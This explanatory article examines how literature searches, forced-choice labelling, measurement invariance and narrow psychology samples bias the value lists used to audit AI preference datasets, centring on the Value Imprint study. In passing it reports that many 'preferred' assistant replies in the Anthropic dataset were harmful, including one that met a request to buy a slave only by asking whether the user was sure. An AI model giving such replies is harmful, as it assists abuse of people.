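# How publication and sampling biases shape the value lists used to audit AI

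## What a value list is and how bias can enter it

A value list, or value taxonomy, is a fixed set of named values, often grouped into categories, that researchers use to label texts or score answers. A value is something people consider good or worth living by, such as honesty, security or respect for one's parents. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers drew up such lists, mostly to compare people or countries, long before anyone applied them to computers. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to the texts that developers train those models on. A value audit is a study that uses a value list to describe which values a model or its training data expresses.

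An audit can report only the values on its list. Most lists come from published literature, or from questionnaires that psychologists first tested on narrow samples, mostly of people in Western countries. If a value is missing from an audit's results, the results alone do not show whether the AI system does not express that value or the list left it out.

### Two ways to audit with a list

Some auditors read a sample of texts, assign each one to a category from the value list, and count the texts in each category. The texts often come from a preference dataset, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers that developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Value Imprint*, with a list drawn from nine journals.

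Other auditors give the model a questionnaire written for people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. Its methods come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Each question or statement in a questionnaire is called an item, and several items together measure a construct, an abstract attribute such as shyness or a concern for fairness. In the simplest case, the auditor rewrites each item as a prompt and scores the model's replies as if a person had given them. Ye and colleagues treat a construct in a language model as a regular pattern in its output, and they do not take the score as evidence of an inner life. They think a study that only administers a questionnaire and reports the scores has limited scientific value.

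When labellers assign values to texts, most problems come from how the list of values was made and from what labellers do when nothing on it fits. Questionnaires have those problems too, and a score may not mean the same thing for everyone who answers.

### The path from a value to a category

Suppose researchers build a value list by reviewing published literature. Six things have to happen for filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, to become a category.

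1. Someone writes about it. People pass on many values through habit, proverbs or ritual, and no scholar may have taken them up.
2. A journal or press publishes the work.
3. The collection that the researchers search includes it. Sterne, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing reporting biases*, a handbook chapter for people who review medical evidence, describe publication as a continuum. It runs from drafts that colleagues pass around, through conference talks, to papers in journals that the major databases index. A search usually reaches only the far end.
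4. The search phrase matches. An essay on *xiao*, the Chinese word for filial piety, may never contain the words "human value".
5. A reviewer keeps the work at screening. Reviewers discard works that they cannot open, cannot read or consider off the topic.
6. A coder, the person who reads the work and writes down which value it concerns, gives the value its own name.

The last step is the only one where a value can disappear even though the work describing it is included. A coder who already has "duty" on the list may well file the essay on *xiao* under duty. The same thing happens when researchers merge similar names into broader categories. Merging is necessary because a list with four hundred entries would be useless for labelling, but every merger depends on somebody's view of which values are alike.

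Questionnaires go through a similar but shorter process. Psychologists write or collect an item pool, which is a set of candidate questions or value words. They test the pool on a sample of people and drop the items that perform badly. The questionnaire will miss any value that nobody put in the pool, and it can also lose a value if the people in the sample happen to answer its items in an uninformative way.

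### A simple model of the path

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a single work on a value gets through every step after it is written. We calculate p by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, as survey statisticians do to find the chance of selection in a multi-stage survey.

Suppose that for each of two values, A and B, half of the works find a publisher, half of those that the search returns survive screening, and the coder names the value in half of the remainder. The searched collection holds half of the published works on A but a tenth of those on B, and the search phrase matches 80% of the collection's works on A but 16% of its works on B. Multiplying these rates gives a p of 0.05 for A and 0.002 for B, so B's two fivefold disadvantages combine into a 25-fold one.

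Now let n be the number of works that people have written on the value. One work fails with probability 1 - p. If the works survive or fail independently of each other, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 - (1 - p)^n

*Construction and use of sample weights* (Yansaneh, 2003), a draft chapter for a United Nations handbook on household surveys, gives the general form of this formula for a household that appears several times on the register a survey samples from, and so has more chances of being selected.

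With 200 works on each value, A has about a 0.99996 chance of reaching the list and B has about a 0.33 chance. Two out of three lists built this way would therefore lack B, even though scholars wrote as much about it as about A. A needs 59 works to have a 95% chance of at least one surviving, while B needs about 1,500.

The independence assumption is generous for B, because works on the same value tend to share a language, journals and vocabulary. A search that misses one will probably miss others too. If all 200 works on B passed or failed together, B's chance would be 0.002, the same as for a single work. A real literature presumably falls between this case and full independence.

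### When every text must get a label

The labelling rule determines what happens to texts that express a value missing from the list. Under forced-choice labelling, every text must receive one category from the list, with no "none of these" option.

A labeller might sort ten texts using a list with three categories: knowledge, duty and well-being. Three texts express the value of knowledge, two duty and two well-being. The other three express filial piety, which is not on the list. For these three, the labeller chooses duty for a man who asks how to get leave from work to look after his father, well-being for a woman who asks what to cook for her ageing mother, and knowledge for a writer who asks how to hold a memorial for a grandfather properly.

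| Category | Texts that express it | Count under forced choice | Count with "none of these" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Duty | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Well-being | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Filial piety | 3 | not on the list | not on the list |
| None of these | 0 | not offered | 3 |

The forced-choice counts add up to ten, and nothing looks wrong. A different set of texts, with four on knowledge, three on duty, three on well-being and none on filial piety, would produce the same counts. The auditor could not tell the two sets apart by any calculation on the labels and would have to go back to the texts.

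Auditors commonly have several people label the same texts and check how often they choose the same category. High agreement is good evidence that the labellers apply a value list consistently, but it is no evidence that the list is complete. If the labellers in the example had decided beforehand that anything about caring for parents counts as duty, they would agree perfectly, and duty would rise from two texts to five and become the largest category.

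A "none of these" option would at least leave three texts for somebody to look at, though what they have in common would still have no name. Obi and colleagues gave each text one label, and the counts for their seven categories add up to 6,501, the total number of texts they labelled by hand.

### Publication bias, skew and coverage error

Sterne and colleagues define publication bias as the publication or non-publication of findings depending on the nature and direction of the results. People often use the term more loosely, for any lopsidedness in what gets published. In medicine, publication bias in the strict sense is large. Sterne and colleagues cite a review of five groups of clinical trials in which the odds of publication were 3.9 times as high for statistically significant results as for the rest. Among studies approved by one Sydney hospital's ethics committee, 55 of 76 with positive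 results were published, compared with 3 of 15 with negative results.

Psychology, where most value questionnaires come from, shows signs of publication bias. Of 294 studies that psychology journals published in the 1950s, 97.3% reported a statistically significant result. Sterne and colleagues treat such surveys of published results as only indirect evidence of bias, because nobody knows how many of the tested hypotheses were true.

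Publication bias in the strict sense can hardly affect a value list built from philosophy journals, because a philosopher's essay on, say, filial piety has no positive or negative result. But it could affect a questionnaire's reputation. If researchers never publish their findings that a questionnaire works badly in their country, the literature will overstate how well it works across countries.

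A database can be skewed by venue, language or region even if every editor ignores the direction of results. For example, it may contain mostly English-language journals. These skews are easily confused with the "language bias" and "location bias" that Sterne and colleagues define, in which a study's results determine the language or type of journal it appears in. The distinction matters in practice because a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect size against its precision, can suggest that unfavourable results are missing from a literature but cannot reveal that a whole language is missing.

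Survey statisticians have a separate set of terms for things that had no chance of selection. The target population is the set of units they want information about. The sampling frame is the list or device that gives them access to those units. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines coverage errors as discrepancies between the statistics for the target population and those for the frame. For a value list, the target population would be the values that people hold, and the frame would be the searched journals or the item pool. Coverage error is then the error that arises because some values had no chance of entering the list.

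Yansaneh explains that a household selected for a survey with probability 1/50 stands for 50 households, so statisticians can correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting each household accordingly. No such weight exists for a probability of zero. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, show that the resulting bias in an average equals the share of the population left out multiplied by the difference between the average of those who could take part and the average of those who could not. If one person in five has no internet access, and these people average 5 on a six-point question while everyone else averages 4, the true average is 4.2. A web survey will produce an average of about 4, however many people answer.

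The same holds in the model of the path. Value B, with p = 0.002, gains from a bigger literature or a second search. But if a value's entire literature is in a language the reviewers exclude, p = 0 and the formula gives zero for any n.

A statistical office can estimate how many households its survey frame misses, for instance by checking the frame against other records. There is no register of human values to check a value list against, so the share of values left out and the size of the resulting error are unknown. No one can tell from a finished list whether an absent value had a small chance of being included or no chance at all.

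### Factor analysis and comparisons between groups

The categories in many questionnaires come partly from patterns in people's answers. Researchers usually find these patterns with factor analysis, in which they infer underlying dimensions, called factors, from answers that tend to rise and fall together.

Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, study three items from the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of Europeans every two years. Respondents rate how similar they are to three people: somebody who wants equal treatment for everyone in the world, somebody who tries to understand people unlike themselves, and somebody who cares for nature. Those who identify with one of these people tend to identify with the others, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The factor that would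 account for these correlations is universalism, one of the values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory.

The model behind the method is an equation for each item:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The factor is the person's level of universalism. The loading is how much the answer changes when the factor changes by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose factor score is zero, and the error is everything else that influences the answer. On a standardized scale, the correlation between two items that share a single factor equals the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.6 would correlate at 0.36, which is about the correlation in the survey.

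Factor analysis can find structure only among the items that people answered. If the pool has no items on filial piety, even a large, varied sample will not yield a filial piety factor. The sample still matters when the pool does include them. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to an item, it will barely correlate with other items, and researchers will probably drop it, even though near-unanimity could mean that the value is very important to these people.

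When researchers want to use an existing questionnaire on new groups, they test whether it measures the same thing in the same way across groups. This property is called measurement invariance, and the test has three steps.

Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. If it holds, researchers can say that the same factors appear in each group, but they can't yet compare any quantities. Without it, scores on a factor have no common meaning across groups and can't be compared.

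Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit rise in a value moves the answers by the same amount in each country. If a one-unit rise in universalism moved the answers by 0.8 points in one country and 0.4 in another, the relation between the answers and age, for example, would look different in the two countries even if universalism and age were related in the same way in both. Equal loadings allow researchers to compare how the value relates to other things across countries.

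Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, and researchers can compare averages only when it holds. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both country X and country Y, and people in X are more universalist, with an average factor score of 0.5 against 0 in Y. The intercept is 3.0 in X but 3.8 in Y, perhaps because the translation sounds milder or because people there are readier to agree with an interviewer. The average answer is then 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4 in X and 3.8 in Y, so Y ranks higher although its people hold the value less strongly. Comparisons within Y are unaffected, because adding 0.8 to everyone's answer doesn't change their order. Equal loadings are therefore enough for studying relations but not for ranking countries.

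Researchers fit the three models in turn and check how much each new restriction worsens the fit. Zercher and colleagues describe one common rule, which treats a fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (where 1 is a perfect fit), together with a worsening on a second measure, as a sign that invariance has failed. Questionnaires tend to fail at the third step. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several scales. Structure and loadings matched on all of them, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the index by 0.023 to 0.061, so the paper advises caution with its own comparisons of averages.

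The test can also miss a bias that affects every item. It can detect a shift in the intercept of one or two items, because those items then no longer fit the pattern of the others. But if all three universalism items have a loading of 0.8 and all three intercepts are 0.8 higher in Y, the data look exactly as they would if the people of Y were one unit more universalist, so the test would pass even though the ranking was wrong.

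How often values pass depends on how strict the test is. Zercher and colleagues examined the three universalism items in 15 European countries over six rounds of the survey, a total of 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. The traditional test, which requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal, allowed a comparison of averages for 37 of the groups. A newer Bayesian version, which tolerates small differences in both, allowed one for 73. Simulations suggest that such small differences do little harm, so the higher figure may be more sensible, but the extra 36 groups come from applying a looser standard to the same answers. The study also covers only one value and only European countries.

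An auditor who sets a chatbot's universalism score beside the average for Sweden is comparing averages, so all three steps must hold between the model and the Swedes. Ye and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about what they call construct equivalence, which is whether a construct such as values means the same thing for a language model as for a person. The standard test is hard to apply because it relies on differences between many respondents, and it is unclear who the respondents would be when the subject is one model. Running the model a thousand times gives a thousand answers, but they vary because of how the program samples words. The answers also change with the wording of the prompt, so the model may have a different intercept for every phrasing of the question.

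## Value Imprint: a list drawn from nine journals

Obi and four colleagues, all at Purdue University in Indiana, wanted to know which human values developers pass on to chatbots through preference datasets. They compiled the list for *Value Imprint* from published literature and reported in an appendix how many articles remained after each stage, so readers can trace the path from journal to category. They presented the study as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2024.

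### From 13,363 search results to 120 articles

On 31 October 2023, the researchers searched nine journals for the phrase "human value", with no limit on dates. They sorted the results by relevance and collected some from each journal. The last column of the table, counted from their references, shows how many of the articles behind the finished list came from each journal.

| Journal | Results | Collected | Share collected | Cited as a source for the list |
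|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Journal of Philosophy* | 4,136 | 208 | 5% | 6 |
| *Ethics* | 3,769 | 400 | 11% | 18 |
| *The Journal of Value Inquiry* | 1,964 | 231 | 12% | 20 |
| *Science, Technology, & Human Values* | 1,744 | 581 | 33% | 16 |
| *The Philosophical Review* | 544 | 240 | 44% | 2 |
| *Noûs* | 541 | 269 | 50% | 10 |
| *The Journal of Ethics* | 384 | 175 | 46% | 16 |
| *Utilitas* | 280 | 256 | 91% | 16 |
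| *Axiomathes* | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Other journals and books | | | | 6 |
| Total | 13,363 | 2,361 | 18% | 110 |

The researchers collected a much larger share of the search results from some journals than from others. They took 256 of the 280 results from *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian philosophy, but only 208 of the 4,136 from *The Journal of Philosophy*, and they give no rule for where they stopped. If they worked down from the top of each list, they would have collected an article ranked 250th in *Utilitas* but not one ranked 250th in *The Journal of Philosophy*, regardless of its topic.

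The search phrase probably favoured *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, because the journal's title contains the plural of "human value". A search engine that checks journal titles or page headers would return its articles regardless of their content. This is an inference, since Obi and colleagues do not discuss it, but the journal did supply 581 articles, a quarter of everything they collected and more than any other. Screening seems to have removed most of the advantage, so the effect on the finished list looks small. Only 16 of the journal's articles appear among the cited sources, the same number as from *The Journal of Ethics*, which had supplied 175.

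After removing 35 duplicates, the researchers had 2,326 articles to screen. They dropped 158 that they could not open, 425 that were not research articles, and 1,623 that in their judgement did not discuss human values in a way relevant to AI. That left 120, about one in twenty. They dropped none for being in a language other than English.

The zero for language is misleading. The nine journals publish in English, so choosing them had already excluded anything written in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. In the previous section's model, those works had p = 0 before screening began.

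The relevance test accounts for about three quarters of the rejections and is the test that depends most on the reviewers. Obi and colleagues acknowledge relying on "informed subjective judgment". Their examples of relevant values are justice, fairness, autonomy, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety and human dignity, all familiar from debates about AI ethics. A reviewer would easily accept an essay on privacy, but would accept one on the respect due to ancestors only if they could see what it had to do with chatbots.

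### The seven categories

For each article that survived, the researchers asked which human value it mainly discussed, and wrote down one. They then grouped similar values and checked that each was a part of its category, as trustworthiness is a part of duty. Finally, they checked that the values in each group belonged to roughly the same ethical tradition. They ended up with seven categories:

- Information Seeking: getting information for immediate practical use, such as directions to the airport.
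- Wisdom/Knowledge: learning for the sake of deeper understanding, along with skill, creativity and discipline.
- Duty/Accountability: obligations to society and at work, such as obeying the law and keeping confidences.
- Civility/Tolerance: courtesy, cooperation, modesty and patience.
- Empathy/Helpfulness: kindness, generosity and compassion.
- Well-being/Peace: health, happiness, security and environmental sustainability.
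- Justice/Human & Animal Rights: equality, fairness, autonomy, dignity and the protection of animals.

Some of these categories draw about half their articles from a single journal. Seven of the 14 articles behind Wisdom/Knowledge come from two volumes of *The Journal of Value Inquiry*. Four from 2019 are about wisdom and three from 2021 are about virtue and skill, so both groups look like themed issues. If the editors had picked other themes, the category might have had half as many sources. Eight of the 15 articles behind Duty/Accountability come from *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, and the category includes the duties that technology practitioners owe to users.

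Information Seeking has the weakest connection to the literature. Obi and colleagues cite seven articles for it, three of them from the thoroughly searched *Utilitas*. Four of the seven have titles about utilitarianism or consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. A person who seeks information, such as directions, does want a result, but these four articles are hardly about seeking information.

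The category's description, however, fits chatbot users very well, and includes a remark that the category was the most common in the preference data. The researchers did exploratory labelling before the main round and refined their codebook as they went, so the category probably came more from the texts they were labelling than from the journals. Drawing on the data is a sensible way to fill gaps in a list, but researchers can fill only the gaps they notice.

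### Values without a category

No category covers tradition, loyalty, deference to elders or superiors, or sanctity (the sense that some things are holy or pure). The roughly 70 sub-values also omit all four, although they list joy, bliss and euphoria separately. Of the 110 cited articles, five have titles about animals, and none has a title that mentions tradition, loyalty, obedience or the sacred.

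Some sub-values come close, such as order, unity, etiquette and obeying the law. Obi and colleagues also designed the list so that others could add missing values to the existing categories. But if loyalty were added under duty, it would be as hard to spot in the counts as filial piety was in the earlier example.

These values do come up in connection with AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a table of the values an annotator found in people's answers, among them Loyal and Devout. Every mention of either was positive, but the table gives only percentages, so there may have been very few mentions.

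Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their focus was "primarily on Western values", which they attribute to their literature and to the datasets, where the conversations are also mostly Western. They warn that their classifier may work badly on non-Western data, and that researchers with a different list might interpret the same dataset differently. The labellers came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, so they were more varied than the sources, but they could choose only from the seven categories.

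The researchers compared their list with a well-known alternative, Schwartz's theory of basic values, which does have categories for tradition and conformity. They prefer their own list because its categories apply more directly to exchanges between people and AI and are easier to translate into things an AI system should do. They also say that Information Seeking and Wisdom/Knowledge suit machines that process information, and that Civility and Duty bear on current debates about content moderation and accountability.

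All four reasons concern how well the list fits AI, not how many human values it covers. Fitting a list to AI also risks circularity, because auditors who tailor it to what chatbots already do will tend to find that chatbots do those things.

### How inward-looking the journals are

A deeper search of the same journals would probably not have filled the gaps. For *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (2018), Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues recorded the original language of all 3,556 works cited by articles in recent issues of twelve prestigious English-language journals, including *The Philosophical Review*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Noûs*. English accounted for 97%. Of the 2,166 cited works published since 2000, only one was originally in another language. The few older exceptions were in ancient Greek, Latin, German, French or Italian, so the articles cited no work originally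 written in Chinese, Sanskrit or Arabic, even in translation.

The editorial boards are similar. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 538 (96%) of the 562 board members at 15 such journals worked in mainly English-speaking countries. Only four worked outside both these countries and Europe.

Philosophers who write in other languages cite more work from outside their own language. In leading Chinese-language journals, 51% of the cited works were originally in Chinese and 31% in English. In leading Spanish-language journals, only 20% were originally in Spanish and 44% in English. But Chinese journals that specialize in the history of Chinese philosophy were also insular, citing Chinese works 98% of the time.

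These figures date from 2016 and 2017, and they measure what philosophers cite, which can differ from what they write about. Some philosophers discuss filial piety in English, for instance in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. Obi and colleagues could have included that journal without needing translations.

### Labelling the preference data

The researchers first applied the list to Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 169,352 pairs of conversations with an AI assistant. Crowdworkers had marked the better reply in each pair. The researchers randomly sampled 6,501 texts and gave each a single label.

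To check that they understood the categories in the same way, all five labelled the same 200 texts and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They scored an alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the 200 texts had the same mix of labels as the full sample, two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree on about 75% of texts, so the score means they disagreed on about 11%. This is a good result, but it came after several rounds of discussion and practice, and outsiders who had only the written definitions might do worse.

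The team then trained a classifier on 80% of the labelled texts. It was based on RoBERTa, a language model that can learn to sort texts into categories. On the remaining texts, the classifier gave the same label as the humans 80% of the time. The team also checked 500 of its later decisions by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

Value Imprint ran the classifier on the whole Anthropic dataset and two others. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons contains questions with answers from a model that could browse the web. Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.

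| Dataset | Texts | Wisdom/Knowledge | Information Seeking | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, preferred replies | 169,352 | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected replies | 169,352 | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 19,578 | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets lean towards information and away from "prosocial" values such as justice and well-being. The broad pattern is strong, but several details are shaky.

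Information Seeking was more common than Wisdom/Knowledge in the hand-labelled sample (36.96% to 30.75%), but the classifier reversed the order. The boundary between the two categories depends largely on how urgent and specific a request seems, and it can be hard to see. Obi and colleagues chose Wisdom/Knowledge for a question about which branch of the US military has the most personnel, although it asks for a single fact. The categories' combined share is more stable, at 68% by hand and 66% by classifier.

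Justice makes up 3.12% of the hand labels but 1.76% of the classifier's. With a random sample of 6,501, the hand-labelled share should fall within about 0.4 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Either the sample was not typical of the dataset or the classifier did worse outside it. In WebGPT Comparisons, 0.04% is about eight texts.

Obi and colleagues also report the classifier's F1 score for each category, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of relevant texts it finds. The classifier scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on five categories, but 0.63 on Empathy and 0.65 on Well-being. They attribute the low scores to a shortage of examples, but Justice had about half as many examples as either and scored highest. A more likely explanation is that Empathy and Well-being overlap with Information Seeking.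 Their example of Well-being, someone asking for the fastest way to lose ten pounds, is also a request for information that the person can use immediately.

### Preferred and rejected replies look the same

In preference training, a model learns to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one, so what it learns depends on how the two differ. But the table's figures for preferred and rejected replies differ by at most 0.13 percentage points. The counts must mostly reflect the user's request, which the two conversations share.

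The examples also support this. In one text under Justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant only asks whether the user is sure. The subject is human rights, but the reply barely defends them. The classifier also reads at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly a hundred English words. In a longer conversation it may never reach the final reply, the only part that differs.

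A text can even count towards a value that the preferred reply violates. Obi and colleagues point to such cases under Civility/Tolerance and treat them as a reason to audit the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), another audit of the same dataset, suggests that they could be common. It examined about 4,200 preferred replies from the part meant to teach harmlessness. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed to give a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative. The number of texts about justice or civility is therefore a poor guide to how much of either a model would learn from them.

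### Source articles compared with labels

Categories with more articles tend to have fewer labels, so the skew in the literature does not carry straight through to the results.

| Category | Cited articles | Share of articles | Texts labelled by hand | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 33 | 30.0% | 203 | 3.12% |
| Well-being/Peace | 22 | 20.0% | 386 | 5.94% |
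| Duty/Accountability | 15 | 13.6% | 619 | 9.52% |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 14 | 12.7% | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Civility/Tolerance | 11 | 10.0% | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 8 | 7.3% | 396 | 6.09% |
| Information Seeking | 7 | 6.4% | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Total | 110 | 100% | 6,501 | 100% |

Justice and Well-being have half of the articles and 9% of the labels. Information Seeking has the fewest articles and the most labels.

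The articles in the table add up to 110, but Obi and colleagues report keeping 120. Even if the missing ten all belonged to Information Seeking, its share of the articles would rise only to 14%.

The comparison shows that the number of articles behind a category does not directly influence how often labellers use it, so a topic that philosophers write about a lot does not automatically look common in the data. The literature and its reviewers do, however, influence which categories exist and how broad they are.

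The breadth of the categories affects the ranking. The list divides the pursuit of knowledge into two categories but puts fairness, autonomy, human rights and animal rights into one. Merging Information Seeking with Wisdom/Knowledge would have produced a category with 68% of the texts, while splitting Justice into four would have left each part with less than 1% on average. The finding that Justice is the least represented value therefore applies only to this set of seven categories.

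The category boundaries are not entirely fixed either. Obi and colleagues list privacy under Duty/Accountability in their definitions but mention it under Justice in their findings.

### Do information requests really dominate?

The main finding is defensible because most of these texts really are requests for information. Chehbouni and colleagues report that about 73% of the Anthropic dataset comes from a part for which the company told crowdworkers to ask the assistant for advice or help. Typical topics were cooking, history and holidays. An audit of such conversations should find a lot of information seeking, and the 68% that Obi and colleagues found by hand is close to 73%. Any reasonable list would presumably give a similar result. Ordinary chatbot use isn't very different, since practical and knowledge-related values make up 54% of those that *Values in the Wild* (2025) reports from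 real conversations.

There is also evidence that crowdworkers rewarded information, which the profiles of preferred and rejected replies were too similar to show. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses 50 automatically discovered features to predict which reply people prefer. For the Anthropic dataset, the feature that counted most in a reply's favour was "includes educational content".

The finding that prosocial values are scarce is harder to defend. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a language model name, in its own words, every value expressed in each reply in the Anthropic dataset and three others. They then chose 15 values for closer study, leaving out practical and knowledge-related ones. Empathy was by far the most frequent of the 15. In 66,509 pairs of replies, one reply expressed empathy and the other did not, compared with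 31,483 pairs for honesty.

The figure for empathy is too high. People shown a sample of the replies by Arora and colleagues confirmed empathy in only 38% of them, perhaps because they expect a chatbot to sound caring and no longer notice when it does. But empathy remains common after a rough correction. Multiplying each value's count by the share that people confirmed leaves about 25,000 pairs for empathy, 26,000 for honesty and 22,000 for creativity, and fewer than 10,000 for any other value.

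In Value Imprint, Empathy/Helpfulness received only 6.09% of the labels. This figure is not directly comparable with the numbers from Arora and colleagues, because the two studies cover different data and count different things, but the methods suggest why the results diverge. When a user asks for a recipe and the assistant answers warmly, Arora and colleagues can record both helpful information and empathy. Obi and colleagues have to choose one, and they choose the information. The low rank of empathy in Value Imprint looks like a result of this labelling rule.

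The evidence on justice is less clear. Arora and colleagues found it in only 3,590 pairs, which supports the view that it is rare. But they found fairness in 12,418, and Obi and colleagues count fairness as part of Justice.

Neither study shows whether the missing categories matter. In a dataset full of questions about cooking, few texts may express loyalty or a concern for tradition. If so, adding those categories would hardly change the large percentages, but it could still change the small ones. A missing value that was dominant in one text out of fifty would account for 130 of the 6,501 texts, not far below the 203 for Justice. Obi and colleagues have published their labelled texts, so another team could relabel them with a longer list to find out, but none of the later studies discussed here has done so.

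### What became of the list

Obi's article for general readers, *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (The Next Web, 2025), leaves out some of the study's qualifications. Obi describes the imbalance as "embedded in AI systems", but the study examined datasets and did not test any system trained on them. He acknowledges that the companies may no longer use those versions of the datasets, but doesn't mention that the list is mainly Western.

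*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is one of the papers that cite the study. But three projects from 2026 that also examine values in preference data use other lists. Arora and colleagues let a model name the values freely before making their selection.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses 265 values to predict how training will change a model's values. Its authors record the model's internal activity as it processes each preferred and rejected reply, subtract one record from the other, and measure how far the average difference points towards each value. The predictions were generally better than chance, though the authors call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of what they could predict was whether the model would refuse more requests or fewer.

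*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) analyses the Anthropic dataset and five others using 66 values from a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. For each value, a language model estimates how likely a judge who held that value would be to prefer one reply, prefer the other, or have no preference. A pair of replies can therefore count towards several values or none.

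## Whom psychology and AI research study

The list in Value Imprint depends on what philosophers write about. A questionnaire also depends on who answers it, because psychologists keep or drop items based on how test participants answer. Critics say that these participants are mostly American, and that Americans do not represent everyone else well. Critics can show that the samples are narrow by counting who is in them, but to show that this changes the findings, they must compare those people with others.

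### Counting the samples

In *The Neglected 95%* (2008), named after the share of humanity that lives outside the United States, the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett examined who was studied in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association from 2003 to 2007. The journals covered developmental, social, clinical, family, health and educational psychology. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2021) repeated the analysis on 3,447 articles from the same journals for 2014 to 2018.

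| Samples from | 2003–2007 | 2014–2018 | 2014–2018, counting every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| Europe | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Asia | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Latin America, Africa and the Middle East | 1% or less each | 1% or less each | under 1% each |

The American share fell by six percentage points, and European samples made up most of the difference. The share of first authors at American universities fell further, from 73% to 64%, with most of the gains going to Europe and other English-speaking countries. Of the journals' 842 editorial board members in 2018, 82% worked in the United States, one in Latin America and none in Africa.

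The first two columns count each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counts as half American. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample separately, the American share rose to 67%. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where articles often contain many studies, it rose from 60% to 74%. No matching figure exists for the earlier period, so the decline may look different by this measure. When an article didn't say where its participants lived but all its authors worked in one country, Thalmayer and colleagues assumed the participants lived there too.

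In the newest recount, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined all the research on people that six leading psychology journals published in 2024. Americans made up 59% of the samples. If the journals are comparable with Arnett's, that share has fallen nine points in about two decades.

Samples in British journals are less concentrated in one country. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples from five British Psychological Society journals, published from 2021 to 2023. Only 20% came from the UK and 17.7% from the United States, while Western countries as a whole accounted for 67.6%. Excluding the 13.1% of samples with no stated country raises the Western share to about 78%.

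Missing information can change which journal looks most diverse. The *British Journal of Psychology* has the lowest Western share of the five, at 58.4%, but a quarter of its samples have no stated country. Excluding such samples raises its Western share to 78%, and the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology* then has the lowest share, at 68%.

All these counts cover prestigious journals, which are probably narrower than psychology as a whole. *WEIRD psychological science*, an analysis of 921,411 authors, found that higher-impact journals had a larger share of authors from rich Western countries. Research on values is also more international than most. Thalmayer and colleagues name Schwartz's surveys among psychology's global studies, so the samples behind a particular value questionnaire may be much broader than the averages suggest.

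### Whether narrow samples change findings

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in a 2010 review, *The Weirdest People in the World?*, that narrow samples can mislead because results differ between societies. They coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and collected studies that had tested both WEIRD people and others.

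Thalmayer and colleagues recount that the review found Americans were often at one end of the range. Of 16 groups, they were the most susceptible to a visual illusion that psychologists had assumed worked on adults in general. Of 23 groups that played games in which one person decides how to split money with another, Americans were the most concerned about fairness. The review also found differences on smaller scales, such as between Americans and other Westerners, and between undergraduates and other adults.

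The result on fairness matters for value lists because a researcher who studied only Americans would have good reason to make fairness a central category, and would see no sign that other groups might give it less weight.

However, the review could only use topics on which researchers had already compared several groups, and they may be more likely to make such comparisons where they expect a difference. The review therefore shows that a narrow sample can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

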